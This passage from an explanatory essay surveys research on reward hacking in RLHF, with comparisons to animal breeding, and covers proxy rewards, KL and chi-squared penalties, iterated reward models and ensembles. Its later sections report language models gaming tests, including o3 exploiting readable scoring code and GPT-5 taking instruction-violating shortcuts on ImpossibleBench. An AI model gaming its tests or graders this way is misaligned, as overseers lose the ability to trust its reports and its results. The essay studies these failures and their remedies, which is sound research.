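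The theorem also assumes that the person always wants more of each attribute, that every attribute uses up resources, and that the machine optimises without limit. The resource assumption is the most debatable. The Vietnamese prawns grew faster with no drop in survival, and a language model doesn't obviously have to become less accurate to become more polite. The assumption fits better when an answer has a fixed length, because words used for flattery leave fewer for facts.

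Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. In the first, the machine holds every omitted attribute constant. This resembles a breeder's restricted index, but it is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed. In the second, the person keeps updating the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most. On the website, the designer would stop rewarding revenue and engagement once all four attributes were equal. The second remedy works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up.

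### Proxies that hold only for the starting behaviour

Most proxies look reasonable when someone chooses them, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the starting behaviour produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the starting behaviour did.

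One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars affect everyone else's journey. When the cars drive as people do, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers stuck behind them waited indefinitely.

Reward hacking in this sense is narrower than reversal. In the best-of-n example above, quality is falling at a thousand answers per prompt but is still far higher than at the start, so the example wouldn't count as reward hacking.

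The definition leads to a guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a version that is easy to compare with selection among puppies. With both rewards in standard deviations under the starting behaviour, and a correlation of *r* between them:

gain in true reward ≥ *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

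The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the new behaviour is from the old. The smallest possible true gain is the breeder's formula, correlation times the gain in the proxy score, minus the largest loss that could result if the behaviour changed more than the proxy gain required. At a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.6 if χ² is 1, the smallest value possible. If χ² is 2, the worst case is a loss of 0.2.

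The guarantee covers only behaviour that the starting policy sometimes produced. If human drivers never stop on a slip road, a correlation measured on human driving gives no information about cars that stop there.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² divergence instead of the usual KL divergence. If a trained model gives some answer a thousand times as often as before, that answer counts as about 7 in the KL average but about 1,000 in the χ² average. They also recommend comparing the situations a system gets into, not only its individual actions. A program that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time barely changes any single action, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons differ for agents that take many steps, but are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops.

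In the language-model experiment, the starting model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the typical variation between training runs with the KL penalty, so it's weak evidence for switching from KL to χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer can't see. χ² worked across a wider range of strengths, which is a better argument for using it.

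The evidence was much clearer for the insulin program. Penalising changes in its individual actions never improved on the starting policy. A χ² penalty on changes in situations and actions together achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward.

Liu and colleagues go further and train against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their method had better worst-case results than the χ² method in every environment they tested. This is partly to be expected, since their method optimises the worst case directly. They also report higher average rewards and less variation across many levels of correlation.

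### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty discourages a model from changing its answers much on average, but the model can still occasionally give a very strange answer. If the reward for that answer is large enough, even rare use of it can raise the average reward substantially while the penalty stays small.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this can happen when rewards have a heavy tail. Suppose the share of the starting model's answers with a reward above *t* is 1/*t*², for any *t* above 1. A trained model could answer exactly as before, except that once in 200 replies it gives an answer with a reward above 1,000. Its average reward rises by about 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.04 nats. If it instead gives an answer with a reward above 100,000 once in 20,000 replies, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0006 nats. With even higher and rarer rewards,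 the same gain can be reached with as small a divergence as we like, and almost every reply is exactly as good as before.

If the original model's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average reward by 10 requires a KL divergence from that model of at least 50 nats, so a penalty on the divergence works. If the errors in the reward score are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps raising quality, as stricter selection does among puppies.

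The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores of the chatbot's texts showed no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched directly for text with an extreme reward. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of replies would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

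On this evidence, the failure is unlikely with reward models like these. It also isn't needed to explain the falls in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed errors can cause a fall if they depend on quality. Even with heavy tails, training might never find the rare answers. The paper warns about future rewards from other sources and suggests a reward with an upper limit as a precaution.

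### Retraining the reward model between rounds

A reward model learns from the starting model's answers, few of which are very good. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model can therefore become inaccurate at high rewards, which are what the language model is trained to achieve. Developers deal with this by collecting human judgments of the new model's answers, retraining the reward model on them and then continuing to train the language model. This works, but it is slow and expensive.

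Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict that covering the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds instead of one would raise the true reward by β*d* × log *k*. A second round would add 0.69β*d*, a third 0.41β*d*, and a fourth 0.29β*d*.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter language model, small reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, followed by 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

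After one round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, each starting from the original model, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences. For most versions of the procedure, the improvement slowed after the third round, roughly as predicted, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The two choices that mattered most were which data to train each new reward model on and where to start the language model in each round. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of constant size. Restarting from the original language model each time was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero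 in rounds three and four, partly because its answers had become less varied.

This contradicts the 2022 prediction's assumption that each round continues from where the last one stopped. In the experiment, training against the new reward model could not repair a language model that had been damaged by training against an earlier one. Restarting from a point between the original language model and the latest one helped gradually, and more so with larger reward models.

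### Comparing the remedies

Retraining takes human time, so developers would like to make better use of the judgments they already have. One way is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the same data to train five models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. They tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed.

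Taking the lowest score from several reward models, or penalising disagreement between them, prevented any fall in answer quality in best-of-n selection, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Averaging the scores also worked when all the labels were correct, but not when a quarter were wrong, as can easily happen with human judges. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation, but ended it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times as strong, and the language model ended up clearly worse.

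Averaging the scores of five reward models trained on the same data can't remove the errors they share, just as with five sittings of the barking test. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that reward models built on separately pretrained language models worked better together than ones that differed only in the final stage of training, as one would expect if their errors overlapped less. Even so, they all shared some mistakes, and the language model learned to exploit those.

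The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early. It did not improve the best quality the model could reach at a given distance from the original model.

| Remedy | Measured effect | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early, or a KL penalty (Gao and colleagues) | Avoids the fall but doesn't raise the peak | Someone has to find the peak |
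| Five reward models with best-of-n (Coste and colleagues) | Final quality up to about 30% higher with correct labels, 75% higher with noisy ones | Errors that all five share |
| Five reward models with reinforcement learning and a small KL penalty (Coste and colleagues) | No fall in quality | Errors that all five share |
| Fresh comparisons over four rounds (Wolf and colleagues) | Quality stays positive where one round fell below zero | Cost, and smaller gains after round three |

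The percentages compare quality at the end of a long run, when quality under a single reward model may already have fallen from its peak. Stopping sooner would therefore have given part of the ensemble's benefit. The experiments also used different models, so the table can't rank the remedies precisely.

Fresh comparisons are the best remedy for a model that has moved far from its starting point, because only they add information about its new answers. Ensembles get more from existing data with few extra resources, and developers can combine them with the other remedies. Whatever else they do, developers need some form of early stopping, so they need a held-out measure to tell them when to stop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using human judgments for this, along with prompts designed to make the model fail.

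Maier and colleagues add that even a perfect reward would not be enough, because a model trained on limited data for a limited time will not fully satisfy it. The model may, for instance, have learned to recognise insects by the leaves behind them, and no one will notice until someone shows it an insect on a plain background. Checks therefore have to include situations that were rare in training.

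### Passing the test without doing the task

When the task is to write a program, developers can replace the reward model with automatic tests that the program must pass. Flattery can't change a test's result, but the tests cover only what their author thought to check.

This problem is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by random change and selection. One story is about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by keeping the altered versions that pass the most tests. Given a broken sorting program, GenProg evolved one that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Random changes had reached an easier way to pass, although GenProg had no model of what sorting was or how the test worked.

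Language models have done similar things while knowing more about the situation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 tried to exploit the scoring in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research-programming tasks, and in 0.7 per cent on a larger, more varied set of software tasks. METR thought one reason for the difference was that the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set. When researchers later asked o3 whether the user had wanted such behaviour, it said no.

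*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the same tendency by changing tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by taking a shortcut that violated the instructions. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Such shortcuts would be much less common in ordinary work, because honest solutions can usually pass.

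### How far the comparison with breeding goes

A reward model is most like a genomic predictor. Each is fitted to one population and then used on another that its own use has produced. A reward model becomes less accurate as the answers change, just as the maize predictor did as the plants changed, and new measurements help in both cases.

Training and breeding are partly alike in how they lose variation. A language model trained for too long gives less varied answers, which leaves less to select from in the next round, as in an inbred herd. But a developer can easily go back to a saved copy of the original model, whereas the rabbit breeders in Valencia had to freeze embryos to keep their founding generation.

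Training is also much faster than breeding. The Taiwanese researchers needed many years to breed eleven generations of ducks, whereas Wolf and colleagues' four rounds took 24,000 training steps. Wolf and colleagues checked quality every 300 steps, so they could see it rise and then fall in detail, while a breeder gets only one measurement per generation. This advantage is smaller when people have to check quality, because a model can change a great deal before anyone has read enough of its answers.

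Best-of-n resembles one round of choosing puppies, since it can pick only from what the starting model writes. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to compute a small change to every parameter, and thousands of such changes can lead to answers that the starting model would practically never give. A developer would need about 10⁸⁷ answers per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 200 nats with best-of-n. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because reinforcement learning also changes the model in ways unrelated to the reward. Still, a breeder who keeps choosing from ordinary litters makes much more gradual changes than reinforcement learning does, and every animal along the way has to be healthy enough to breed.

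The most important difference from the breeder's case is that a language model can have information about its grader. A puppy that freezes in front of a stranger doesn't know that someone is timing it, so adversarial failure needed a farmer who had heard about the test. A capable model can game the test itself, because it can read the test, work out what would pass and produce it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. Three years later, o3 was exploiting scoring code that it could read.
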